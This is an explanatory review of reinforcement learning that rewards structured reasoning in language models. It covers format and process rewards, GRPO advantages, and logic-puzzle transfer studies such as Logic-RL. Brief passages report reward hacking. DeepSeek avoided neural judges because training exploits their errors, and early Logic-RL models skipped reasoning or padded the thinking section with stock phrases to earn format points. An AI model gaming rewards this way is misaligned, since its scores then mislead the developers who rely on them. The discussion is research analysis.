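# Rewarding structured reasoning in reinforcement learning for language models: the claimed benefits and the evidence against them

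## What does it mean to reward structured reasoning?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers a question. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by scoring its behaviour, can improve those answers. The score may depend only on the answer, or also on the reasoning, such as whether it sits inside the required tags, whether each step follows from the last, or whether the model checks its work. Rewarding structured reasoning literally means including the reasoning in the score. Since early 2025, many papers have reported that such rewards make models reason better, and others have disputed those reports. Much of the dispute is about how the training works.

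### From predicting text to writing out reasoning

Training starts with a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Such a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model to reproduce good responses that developers have collected for a set of instructions, a method known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model then answers the same question with "Paris".

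Papers on reasoning often blur the distinction between base and instruction-tuned models. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its starting point but calls them "base" models. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does the same with the instruction-tuned Qwen model from which its main run began. A safer term is "starting model", meaning the exact checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, from which a reinforcement learning run begins. Readers need to know which kind of model it was because a true base model may fail a test by rambling or never stating an answer, so it can gain much more than an instruction-tuned model from learning to respond in the expected way.

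A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* defines reasoning in language models as the ability to produce these intermediate steps before answering. A model can meet this definition even if the steps are unsound or the answer doesn't depend on them.

### Learning from sampled answers

SFT can teach a model to write chains of thought, but a person or a stronger model has to supply the examples. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead. A language model samples each token from the probabilities it computes, so its responses to the same question vary. The training program samples several responses, scores them, adjusts the network to make the high-scoring ones more probable, and repeats. Lambert notes that a run may go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands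 of times.

This procedure requires responses to the same problem to score differently, so that the program can favour some over others. If the starting model solves a problem every time or never, the responses all score the same. Many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves in, say, 20 to 80 per cent of attempts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, scores responses with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a checking program. If a question asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the program compares the response's marked final answer with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it runs the code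 against a set of tests.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A response that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out scores as well as one with flawless arithmetic. Rewards on the reasoning are meant to fill this gap.

### How rewards become updates

The algorithm behind much of this work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without the critic and compares each response with the others that the model gave to the same question. If the rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then response i, with reward rᵢ, has the advantage

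Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. To limit the size of the change, the algorithm stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has shifted too far from its value at sampling time, and most versions also penalize drift from a reference copy of the model.

With an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so reinforcing a correct solution makes its irrelevant remarks more probable along with its decisive step.

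A format reward is given for laying out the response as required, typically with the reasoning inside "think" tags and the answer inside "answer" tags. Xie and colleagues gave 1 point for the right format and −1 for the wrong one, then 2 points for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one that the program could not read. A response in the right format therefore totals 3 if the answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, while a response in the wrong format totals −3. The table applies GRPO, which Xie and colleagues did not use, to two groups of four responses with these totals.

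| Group | Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Right answer, right format | 3 | 1.52 |
| | Wrong answer, right format | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| | Wrong answer, right format | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| | Wrong format | −3 | −1.29 |
| No right answer | Wrong answer, right format | −0.5 | 0.58 |
| | Wrong answer, right format | −0.5 | 0.58 |
| | Wrong answer, right format | −0.5 | 0.58 |
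| | Wrong format | −3 | −1.73 |

In the group with one right answer, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.14. The correct response scores well above the rest, and a correctly formatted wrong answer is slightly discouraged. In the group without a right answer, the mean falls to −1.125, which gives the same wrong answer a positive advantage. The update then makes three wrong answers more probable because they used the right tags. An outcome reward alone would have scored all four responses the same, so the model would have learned nothing from this question, whereas adding the format reward teaches it only the format.

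If the final test counts only answers in the required tags, learning to use the tags raises measured accuracy even though the model can't solve any new problems. On hard questions, where right answers are rare at the start, this learning can raise the average reward for some time.

Making the format reward smaller does not remove the effect. When responses differ only in format, the format reward accounts for all the variation in their rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. If one response in four is malformed, the normalized values are 0.58 for each well-formed response and −1.73 for the malformed one, whether the format reward is 2.5 points or 0.01. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. The table uses the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), averaging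 the squared deviations over all four responses. Dividing their sum by three instead would give 0.5 and −1.5.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to the division, that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. They propose dropping it, in which case a small format reward would produce only small advantages. Lambert points out that this would also give less weight to questions on which a single response succeeds, which may be the hardest and most instructive ones.

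### Four things that go by the same name

Any reward for the form, steps or traits of the reasoning, rather than the answer, can be called a structure reward. The phrase "rewarding structured reasoning" covers several kinds of structure reward, as well as one practice that doesn't reward structure.

Format rewards are the simplest and most common kind. Lambert lists DeepSeek-R1, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the models trained with them, usually as a minor term beside the reward for correctness. Developers use them because a program has to find the answer in the output, and a predictable layout makes that easy. The check only matches a pattern in the text, so unless the developers add further rules, nonsense between the correct tags earns the same format reward as a proof.

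Process rewards depend on the quality or validity of the intermediate steps. A trained network may score each step, or a program may test the logic. Yu and colleagues mention systems that translate each step into a formal statement and look for steps that are unsupported or contradict others. This is possible only in some domains; *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual RLVR reward as based on the final answer, with richer rewards available when a program can verify parts of the reasoning. With process rewards, GRPO normalizes the reward of each step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow, so different parts of one response can have different advantages. Process rewards cannot guarantee progress, since a chain of valid deductions may not lead to the answer.

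Other rewards apply to features of the reasoning as a whole, such as its length or whether the model checks its results and backtracks from dead ends. DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language, to stop it from mixing languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this slightly lowered performance, but the developers kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text. Yu and colleagues rewarded two subtler traits. One is how much the model's final answer depends on its chain of thought, which they measure by cutting the text short at successive points and forcing an early answer. The other is whether a second model that reads the reasoning reaches the same answer whether or not it sees the question.

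Another approach uses outcome rewards on logic puzzles, most often Knights and Knaves, in which each character always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out which. A program can generate unlimited puzzles of this kind, set their difficulty by the number of characters, and check the solution exactly. The task is structured, but the reward depends only on the final answer and not on how the model reasoned. Researchers hope that a model can solve these puzzles reliably only by careful deduction, and that the habit will carry over to other subjects. Whether it does has to be tested on those subjects.

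In practice, the categories mix. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) describes training on Knights and Knaves puzzles with a reward that checks both the tags and the solution. If a model improves after such training, the cause could be the puzzles, the format reward, or reinforcement learning in general.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Most of the later claims go back to R1-Zero, the experimental companion to DeepSeek's R1, which the company presented in January 2025. Its developers applied GRPO directly to a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT beforehand, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover. They trained it for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 sampled responses per question.

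The reward had two parts with equal weight. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning inside "think" tags. Neither part assessed the content of the reasoning. The developers say they deliberately constrained only the layout, to observe how the model's reasoning would develop unaided.

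Accounts of the experiment often leave out the format reward. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits DeepSeek with showing that "outcome-only" training elicits strong reasoning, and the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* itself describes the reward as based solely on correct answers. That is a fair description of how the reward treated the reasoning steps, but it is wrong about the reward as a whole. Because the answer and format rewards were introduced together, the headline result cannot show what either would have done alone.

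DeepSeek also decided against neural reward models, whether for judging answers or for judging steps. The main reason was reward hacking, in which training drives a model towards outputs that score well without having the quality that the score should measure. A trained judge makes some errors, and a long run of reinforcement learning tends to produce outputs that exploit them. Retraining the judge to correct these errors takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek's later work on R1 supports this concern. The company used preference-based reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The decision against neural reward models left open whether a process reward computed by fixed rules, with no neural judge to exploit, would do better.

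The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, during training, the model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Its responses grew longer and began to include passages in which it stopped, wrote "wait", and went back over its work. DeepSeek presented this as reasoning behaviour that had emerged without anyone teaching it.

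Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for part of the growth in response length. GRPO in its original form divides each response's contribution to the training objective by the response's length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Training can therefore favour longer wrong answers, which makes growing length weak evidence of improving skill. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote reflective passages before any reinforcement learning. Neither finding explains the rise in AIME accuracy, which is too large to dismiss.

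R1-Zero was influential partly because its recipe looked easy. The reward was two crude rules that a small laboratory could write in an afternoon, and the training required no human-written solutions. DeepSeek released the model's weights but not its training data or code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a wave of replications that followed, with the best reward design still an open question. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which repeated this style of training on a range of base models, lists reward design among the factors that shape how reasoning behaviour emerges. The two rules had worked so well that it was natural to think better rules about the reasoning would work better still. Researchers tried stricter formats, logic puzzles, checks on individual steps and rewards for reflection, mostly on models far smaller than DeepSeek's.

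### The comparisons a claim needs

Researchers typically train a model with a structure reward, test it before and after, and report the difference. The difference is real but combines several effects. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accepts that RLVR works where answers can be checked, but argues that gains in "reasoning" should count as provisional until they pass a small set of controls. Three comparisons matter most for structure rewards.

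The trained model has to beat its starting model when the starting model is tested fairly. The prompt alone can change a score substantially. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average score was 0.0 with the prompt DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero and 38.2 with the question alone. A researcher who tested the starting model with DeepSeek's prompt could therefore report a gain of 38 points from training that had only made up for an unsuitable prompt. A fair test uses the prompt that works best for the starting model and reports both strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only in the required format, and lenient accuracy, which counts it in any format.

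The structure reward also has to beat an outcome reward alone, with the same starting model, problems and amount of training. Outcome rewards already raise accuracy, often by a lot, so comparing accuracy only before and after training would overstate the structure reward's effect. Yu and colleagues ran the comparison with an outcome reward alone for their two rewards on traits of the reasoning. The traits became more pronounced, but final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Compared only with the starting model, the same runs would have looked like evidence that rewarding good reasoning produces better answers.

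Finally, to show that a model improved by reasoning, researchers need to compare it with a model trained without writing any reasoning. Yu and colleagues did this by changing the prompt so that the response began with the answer, while keeping the rest of the training the same. On some tasks, the model that answered immediately improved about as much as the model that reasoned first. In those cases, training had taught the model to do the task, and the chain of thought had contributed little to the answers, however orderly it looked.

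## Does training on logic puzzles make a model better at mathematics?

Training on logic puzzles often makes a model better at mathematics, but the gains range from a handful of extra correct answers to more than 20 percentage points. Some of the largest gains probably come in part from models learning to present their answers properly. Much of the work on this question responds to *Logic-RL*, which Xie and colleagues published in February 2025. They trained a model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles and no mathematics problems. They reported that it solved 125% more problems from the AIME competition than before.

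### The puzzles and the reward

Xie and colleagues chose puzzles because a puzzle generator lets researchers set the difficulty, which varies within collections of mathematics problems and is hard to control there.

In one of the examples, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey is a knight, her statement is true, so Oliver is a knave. Both halves of Oliver's statement are then false. An "if and only if" statement is true whenever its two halves agree, so Oliver has told the truth, which a knave cannot do. Zoey must therefore be a knave. Her statement is false, so Oliver is a knight, and his statement is true, as a knight's must be.

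A two-character puzzle has only four possible answers, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. An eight-character puzzle has 256.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an instruction-tuned model adapted to long texts, on puzzles with three to seven characters. They had also tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it kept writing Python code that broke their layout rules. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B learned at almost the same rate as the instruction-tuned version and ended slightly less accurate.

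The reward combined a format score with a larger score for the answer. The format rules were revised several times because early versions gave points to responses with little or no reasoning. Some responses skipped the thinking section or put the reasoning inside the answer tags. Others guessed repeatedly, copied the question, or filled the thinking section with stock phrases such as "thinking process here". Some gave an answer and then went back to thinking.

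Under the final rules, each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, and the program had to be able to read the answer. Xie and colleagues also list genuine reasoning as a requirement, though a pattern-matching rule can check for that only crudely. To make the layout easier to learn, they ended the prompt with the opening "think" tag, so every response began inside the thinking section.

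### What Logic-RL found

Training transformed the model's performance on the puzzles. The table gives the percentage that it solved, by number of characters.

| Characters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% |
| 6 | 6% | 91% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | 1% | 67% |
| Average | 19% | 89% |

After training, the model solved two-thirds of the eight-character puzzles, although the training set contained none of that size. Its average score was higher than the 81% that Xie and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Its responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000 over the first 1,000 training steps.

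Xie and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely memorized its training puzzles. They altered puzzles that it could solve, either by changing one character's statement or by putting the statements in a different order, and computed a memorization score:

memorization = accuracy on the training puzzles × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the starting model on its own correct responses, using the shortest one for each puzzle. This raised accuracy on new puzzles only slightly, while the memorization score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much further, with little or no increase in memorization. The model had evidently learned a method for solving Knights and Knaves puzzles, but this test could not show whether the method helped with other kinds of problems.

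Xie and colleagues tested the model on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and on problems from 2022 and 2023 in the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the easier contests that lead to AIME. They reported relative gains of 125% on AIME, from 4 correct answers to 9, and 38% on AMC, from 29 to 40.

AIME has 30 problems a year, so if the test included all four years, accuracy rose from about 3% to 7.5%. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 3.5 problems from sampling variation alone, so a gain of five could be chance. At checkpoints in the first 1,200 steps, the AIME count moved between 3 and 10. The eleven extra correct answers on AMC are better evidence, and it helps that both scores rose. Together, these results only weakly support the paper's suggestion that the model had acquired "abstract problem-solving schemata". In their discussion, Xie and colleagues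 say more cautiously that it remains to be explored whether the results extend to mathematics and programming on a larger scale.

The experiment also had no control trained without the format reward, so its results cannot show that rewarding structured reasoning improved the model's mathematics. The reward for correct solutions alone might have worked as well. Xie and colleagues describe relaxing the format rules as an open question. They did not train a model on other material with the same reward either, which would have shown whether the puzzles themselves mattered.

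### The same puzzles without a format reward

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used GRPO to train the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,400 Knights and Knaves puzzles. The reward was 1 for a completely correct solution and 0 otherwise. The prompt asked for the usual tags, but the reward did not depend on them. The researchers also trained the same two models on other material, including logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver matches people to attributes using a list of clues, and Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target.

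The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME 2024.

| Training material | Base, MATH500 | Base, AIME | Instruction-tuned, MATH500 | Instruction-tuned, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 10.0 | 69.0 | 13.3 |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.4 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 23.3 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 69.0 | 10.0 | 69.4 | 13.3 |
| Countdown | 67.2 | 13.3 | 72.4 | 20.0 |
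| Mathematics problems | 76.0 | 13.3 | 72.6 | 10.0 |
| Programming problems | 50.8 | 6.7 | 72.0 | 16.7 |

Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles raised both models' MATH500 scores. For the instruction-tuned model, it raised the score as much as training on mathematics problems did. So puzzle training can raise mathematics scores without any format reward.

Li and colleagues then tested the format reward by repeating the puzzle training with four reward schemes: all-or-nothing credit, partial credit, all-or-nothing credit plus a format reward, and a version that penalized wrong solutions. All four gave similar results in mathematics, and the format reward had no clear advantage. Li and colleagues say this contradicts the claims in *Logic-RL* about the benefits of rewarding structured reasoning.

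The AIME results in this table are much less reliable than the MATH500 results. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the base model's gain of 10 points is three more correct answers. The paper also gives two AIME scores for the base model trained on Knights and Knaves with the same prompt, 20.0 in this table and 10.0 elsewhere, and the lower score would mean there was no gain. The model's MATH500 score is 68.4 in both places.

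Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles made both models worse at programming, which should have improved if the puzzles had strengthened reasoning in general. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the base model's score fell from 70.1% to 60.4% and the instruction-tuned model's from 82.9% to 74.4%.

Li and colleagues found that training the base model on a mixture of mathematics and puzzles, rather than on mathematics alone, raised its average on three mathematics tests, including Countdown, from 47.5% to 49.7%. But the mixture also lowered its programming average from 64.2% to 44.9%.

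### Learning how to answer

Training on Knights and Knaves, logic-grid puzzles or Countdown brought the base model to between 67% and 69% on MATH500, even though these puzzles require quite different kinds of thinking. The instruction-tuned model scored 69% before any of this training. One plausible explanation is that all three taught the base model something the instruction-tuned model already did, such as finishing its solution and putting the answer where the testing program would read it. Only training on mathematics problems raised the base model's score well above that level.

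The fall after training on programming problems fits this explanation. Li and colleagues examined the responses and found inconsistent formatting that kept the testing program from extracting answers to questions outside programming.

Changing the prompt had even larger effects. After Knights and Knaves training, the instruction-tuned model scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the prompt used in training, but only 1.8% with the standard Qwen prompt. The model had the same mathematical knowledge in both tests, so most of the difference presumably came from the form of its responses. The base model trained on the same puzzles did better with a plain prompt (72.8%) than with the training prompt (68.4%). The tests by Liu and colleagues showed that an unsuitable prompt can also lower an untrained model's score. Without the untrained base model's score on the plain prompt, it is impossible to tell how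 much of the base model's 12-point gain would remain in a fair test.

A newer model shows a similar pattern. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on four sets of 5,000 questions each. All four produced large gains on MATH500:

| Training material | At the first step | At the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 | 66.3 | 25.7 |
| Knights and Knaves | 36.4 | 60.6 | 24.2 |
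| Multiple-choice science | 41.8 | 62.6 | 20.8 |
| 36 other kinds of puzzle | 40.2 | 58.4 | 18.2 |

Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems, although the puzzle run also had the lowest first measured score. The first scores of the four runs differ by more than 5 points even though every run began from the same model, so small differences between the gains mean little.

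Training on science questions produced nearly the same gain as training on logic puzzles, which would be odd if careful deduction were the cause. Results on GPQA, a difficult science test with four options per question, suggest that the model was also learning to state its answers in a readable form. The starting model scored between 8% and 11%, well below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. A model can score that low by failing to state a readable choice, and learning to state one would raise its score without any new knowledge of science. Knights and Knaves training raised the score to 21.5%, which is still below chance.

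Yang and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen3-4B-Base's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, which reinforcement learning on almost any subject can bring out, but few logic puzzles, so the model needs direct training to improve at them. This would explain why transfer was so uneven. Mathematics training raised the model's score on Knights and Knaves only from 21.3% to 30.3%, while training on the puzzles themselves raised it to 97.7%. By calling logic and puzzle skills "largely domain-specific", Yang and colleagues mean that training on other subjects improves those skills little, which is compatible with puzzle training helping mathematics.

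Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate the effect of pretraining. Their account is also compatible with format learning, because a model may be able to solve a problem but still fail to deliver the answer. In either case, training on puzzles would bring out mathematical knowledge the model already had, and the benefit should shrink once other training has done the same.

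Another of their experiments supports this prediction. In a separate evaluation, in which mathematics scores were higher overall, a model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8% on MATH500, and one trained on Knights and Knaves and then mathematics scored 82.9%. Adding science as a third stage raised the score to 84.0%, but training on the puzzles, then science, then mathematics gave 77.0%. The order of the subjects affected the score far more than including the puzzles did.

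### Models that already answer well

Instruction-tuned models can usually already lay out an answer, so they are a better test of whether puzzles improve mathematical reasoning. They mostly gain less than base models. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Knights and Knaves training raised the instruction-tuned model's MATH500 score by 4.2 points and the base model's by 12.

Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, found a smaller gain. They trained separate models on seven kinds of puzzle, rewarding format and intermediate steps as well as the final solution. They do not name their starting model, but it already solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, so it had little to learn about presenting an answer. Training on Knights and Knaves puzzles raised its average on seven mathematics tests from 44.51% to 45.75%, a gain of 1.24 percentage points (2.78% in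 relative terms).

All of that gain came from two of the tests.

| Test | Before | After Knights and Knaves training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.33 | 20.00 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 32.97 | 39.56 |
| GSM8K | 92.34 | 92.11 |
| MATH | 66.34 | 66.50 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.50 | 47.50 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.59 | 31.41 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.47 | 23.16 |

The improvement on AIME was two problems out of 30. On the questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, it was about six questions, assuming a test of 91, which fits the percentages. The average of the other five tests fell by 0.9 points. In an unweighted average, two extra correct answers on a small test can offset losses on much larger ones.

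The other puzzles gave equally mixed results. Training on zebra puzzles, a type of logic-grid puzzle, lowered the average to 43.95%. Training on nonograms, in which the solver fills in a grid from numerical clues, raised it to 46.82%. Training on all seven kinds together raised it to 48.17%, again with most of the gain on Gaokao, AMC and AIME. Wong and colleagues conclude that variety helps a model learn reasoning methods that carry over. The combined run is better evidence for this than any single-puzzle run, but its scores on three of the other four tests fell slightly.

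A strong model may also have little left to gain. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much newer model than those in the 2025 experiments. They first fine-tuned it on about 1,260 worked examples that used symbolic solvers, which are programs that find solutions to a set of logical constraints. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, which the model could translate into code and pass to a solver. Part of the reward was for code that ran and for translations that were logically equivalent to the original puzzle.

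Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 86.7% to 88.3% after training, or from 208 to 212 correct responses out of 240 (eight attempts at each of 30 problems). The model solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once both before and after training. The two problems it never solved before training accounted for 16 of its 32 failures, so it could have gained at most 16 correct responses without solving a new problem. A test this close to its ceiling can't rule out a larger benefit on harder mathematics. AIME also tests a somewhat different skill, because the training taught the model to hand much of the deduction to a solver.

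The model improved much more on puzzles than on mathematics, where Sun and Meel describe the benefit as limited. On SAT-Bench, the puzzle collection used for training, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 97.2%. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would give about 50%. The starting model scored far below that because the testing program could read fewer than 20% of its answers. Some of the rise therefore came from learning the answer format, but a final score of 97.2% shows that the model also became very good at these puzzles. The skill carried over to the Enigmata puzzle collection, which the model had not trained on, where accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%.

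### When the test resembles the training

Transfer looks stronger when the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 programs that generate questions and check the answers, in categories such as algebra, logic and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on games raised its accuracy on the library's algebra questions from 23.8% to 45.6%, and training on algorithmic tasks raised it to 52.9%. They did not report how logic training affected algebra. Logic training raised accuracy on the cognition category from 11.6% to 24.9% and on graph questions from 19.8% to 28.9%, but slightly lowered accuracy on games.

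These are large changes for an instruction-tuned model, and the test categories were new to it. But the test questions came from the same library as the training questions, and the training reward included 0.2 points for format in addition to 1 point for accuracy. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute the jump in reward at the start of training to the model learning the format. Although the evaluation scored only accuracy, a model that has learned the library's answer format may still score higher in every category.

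They also used two independent mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, but only for models trained on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry questions. Those results cannot show whether puzzles help with mathematics, but they do show that the gain from training can depend heavily on the starting model. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, improved from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, each gained half a point. Since even training on mathematics can help one model much more than another, a puzzle experiment on a single model is weak evidence about models in general. Most of the evidence on puzzle training comes from Qwen models.

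### Gains on harder mathematics

The strongest case for transfer outside the Qwen family comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They object that earlier puzzle experiments mostly scored single attempts on tests no harder than AIME 2024, so the results cannot show whether a model solves new problems or only solves familiar ones more reliably. They therefore also measured pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct, and included OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

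Their starting model was OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. It could solve none of the four kinds of grid puzzle they had chosen, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no correct responses to reward. They therefore first fine-tuned it on correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then ran two versions of reinforcement learning from that checkpoint. One rewarded complete and partial solutions, and the other added a small bonus for correct responses that reached the solution in an unusual way. Neither the fine-tuning nor the reinforcement learning included any mathematics problems.

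| Stage | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4 | 34.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 |
| After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions | 27.0 | 73.1 | 2.7 | 23.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 29.6 | 75.4 | 2.8 | 29.0 |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 28.5 | 76.7 | 3.2 | 36.0 |

On AIME, pass@1 rose from 9.4% to 29.6%. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, so the change is too large to be explained by the size of the test. But fine-tuning on DeepSeek's solutions produced 17.6 points of the 20.2-point gain, before reinforcement learning began. Those solutions were long, full of checking, and written by a much stronger model. The starting model may have improved by imitating that style of working, whatever the subject. To find out how much the puzzles contributed, researchers would need to fine-tune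 the same model on DeepSeek's responses to unrelated questions.

This also helps explain why the gain was so much larger than the 1.6 points Sun and Meel found on the same examination. OLMo started at 9.4% and had not yet learned to reason at length, while Qwen3.5-9B started at 86.7%.

Reinforcement learning on the puzzles then added 2.6 points to AIME pass@1. On OlymMATH-Hard, it left pass@1 almost unchanged but raised pass@32 from 23% to 29%, which means the model solved six more problems at least once in 32 attempts. With the bonus, pass@32 reached 36%. The version with the bonus also beat the fine-tuned model on two other difficult tests, by 3.3 points on Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament problems and by 6 points on the synthetic test OMEGA Explorative. Some real transfer is likely because the differences were consistently in the same direction, but the evidence comes from one starting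 model, and most single attempts at the hardest problems still failed.

Maniparambil and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by training a classifier to label passages of the chain of thought by function, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model almost never proposed hypotheses or backtracked, but it began doing both after fine-tuning on the puzzle solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%, while producing longer runs of computing and checking.

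They think that as the model got better at the puzzles, its first approach usually worked, so it had little need to change course. On hard mathematics problems, the first approach fails more often. The bonus was meant to counter the loss of backtracking and hypotheses. It scored each correct response by how improbable its 100 least likely tokens were under the fine-tuned model, and favoured the highest-scoring responses. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, and hypotheses recovered to about 60% of their earlier level.

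This account is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is limited. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version did not, with 24 successful responses among 512 attempts. The model switched approaches much more often in the successful responses than in the failures, but it did so in only 3 of the 24 successes.

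## Does a reward for the right format improve reasoning?

A format reward often raises test scores, but there is little evidence that it makes a model reason better. Most of the gain seems to come from the model learning to finish its response and state an answer that the checking program can read. Models that already do this gain little, and a harsh penalty for bad formatting can stop a weaker model from learning at all.

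### The case for a format reward

Developers have practical reasons to reward format. If a checking program misses a correct answer buried in a paragraph, it scores the response as wrong, and training discourages a sound solution. Format rules can also block shortcuts. In *Logic-RL*, they stopped the model from skipping its thinking section. A fixed layout may also keep training stable by discouraging rambling.

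Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, found a clear benefit from rewarding format. They trained models to answer factual questions by simulating a web search. The model reasoned inside "think" tags, wrote a query inside "search" tags, and then used its own memory to write what the search might return inside "information" tags. It repeated these steps until it was ready to answer. A right answer earned 1 point in the right format and 0.9 in the wrong one. A wrong answer earned 0.1 in the right format and nothing otherwise.

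When researchers removed the format reward, scores fell on all six of their question-answering tests and responses became much longer. The reported results are for two instruction-tuned Llama models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They think the tags guide the model through the search, and that without them it reasons less coherently and makes less use of what it knows.

Even a format reward of 0.1 can have this large an effect, because GRPO's normalization cancels out the reward's size when responses differ only in format. That can happen here whenever all five responses sampled for a question are wrong.

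The training program also used the "information" tags to find the simulated search results and exclude them from the update. Fan and colleagues found that excluding them raised scores. If a model stopped using the tags properly, the program could no longer exclude the results, and the model would lose that benefit. The experiment therefore shows that the format reward helped this system, but not that an orderly layout helps reasoning in general.

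### A penalty that punishes correct answers

*SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the opposite result in mathematics. The researchers trained ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each model's average score across six mathematics tests rose by between 9 and 22 points, so a format reward is not necessary for this kind of training to work. For two of the models, they also report results with a stricter reward, which gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not using a typesetting command to box the final answer.

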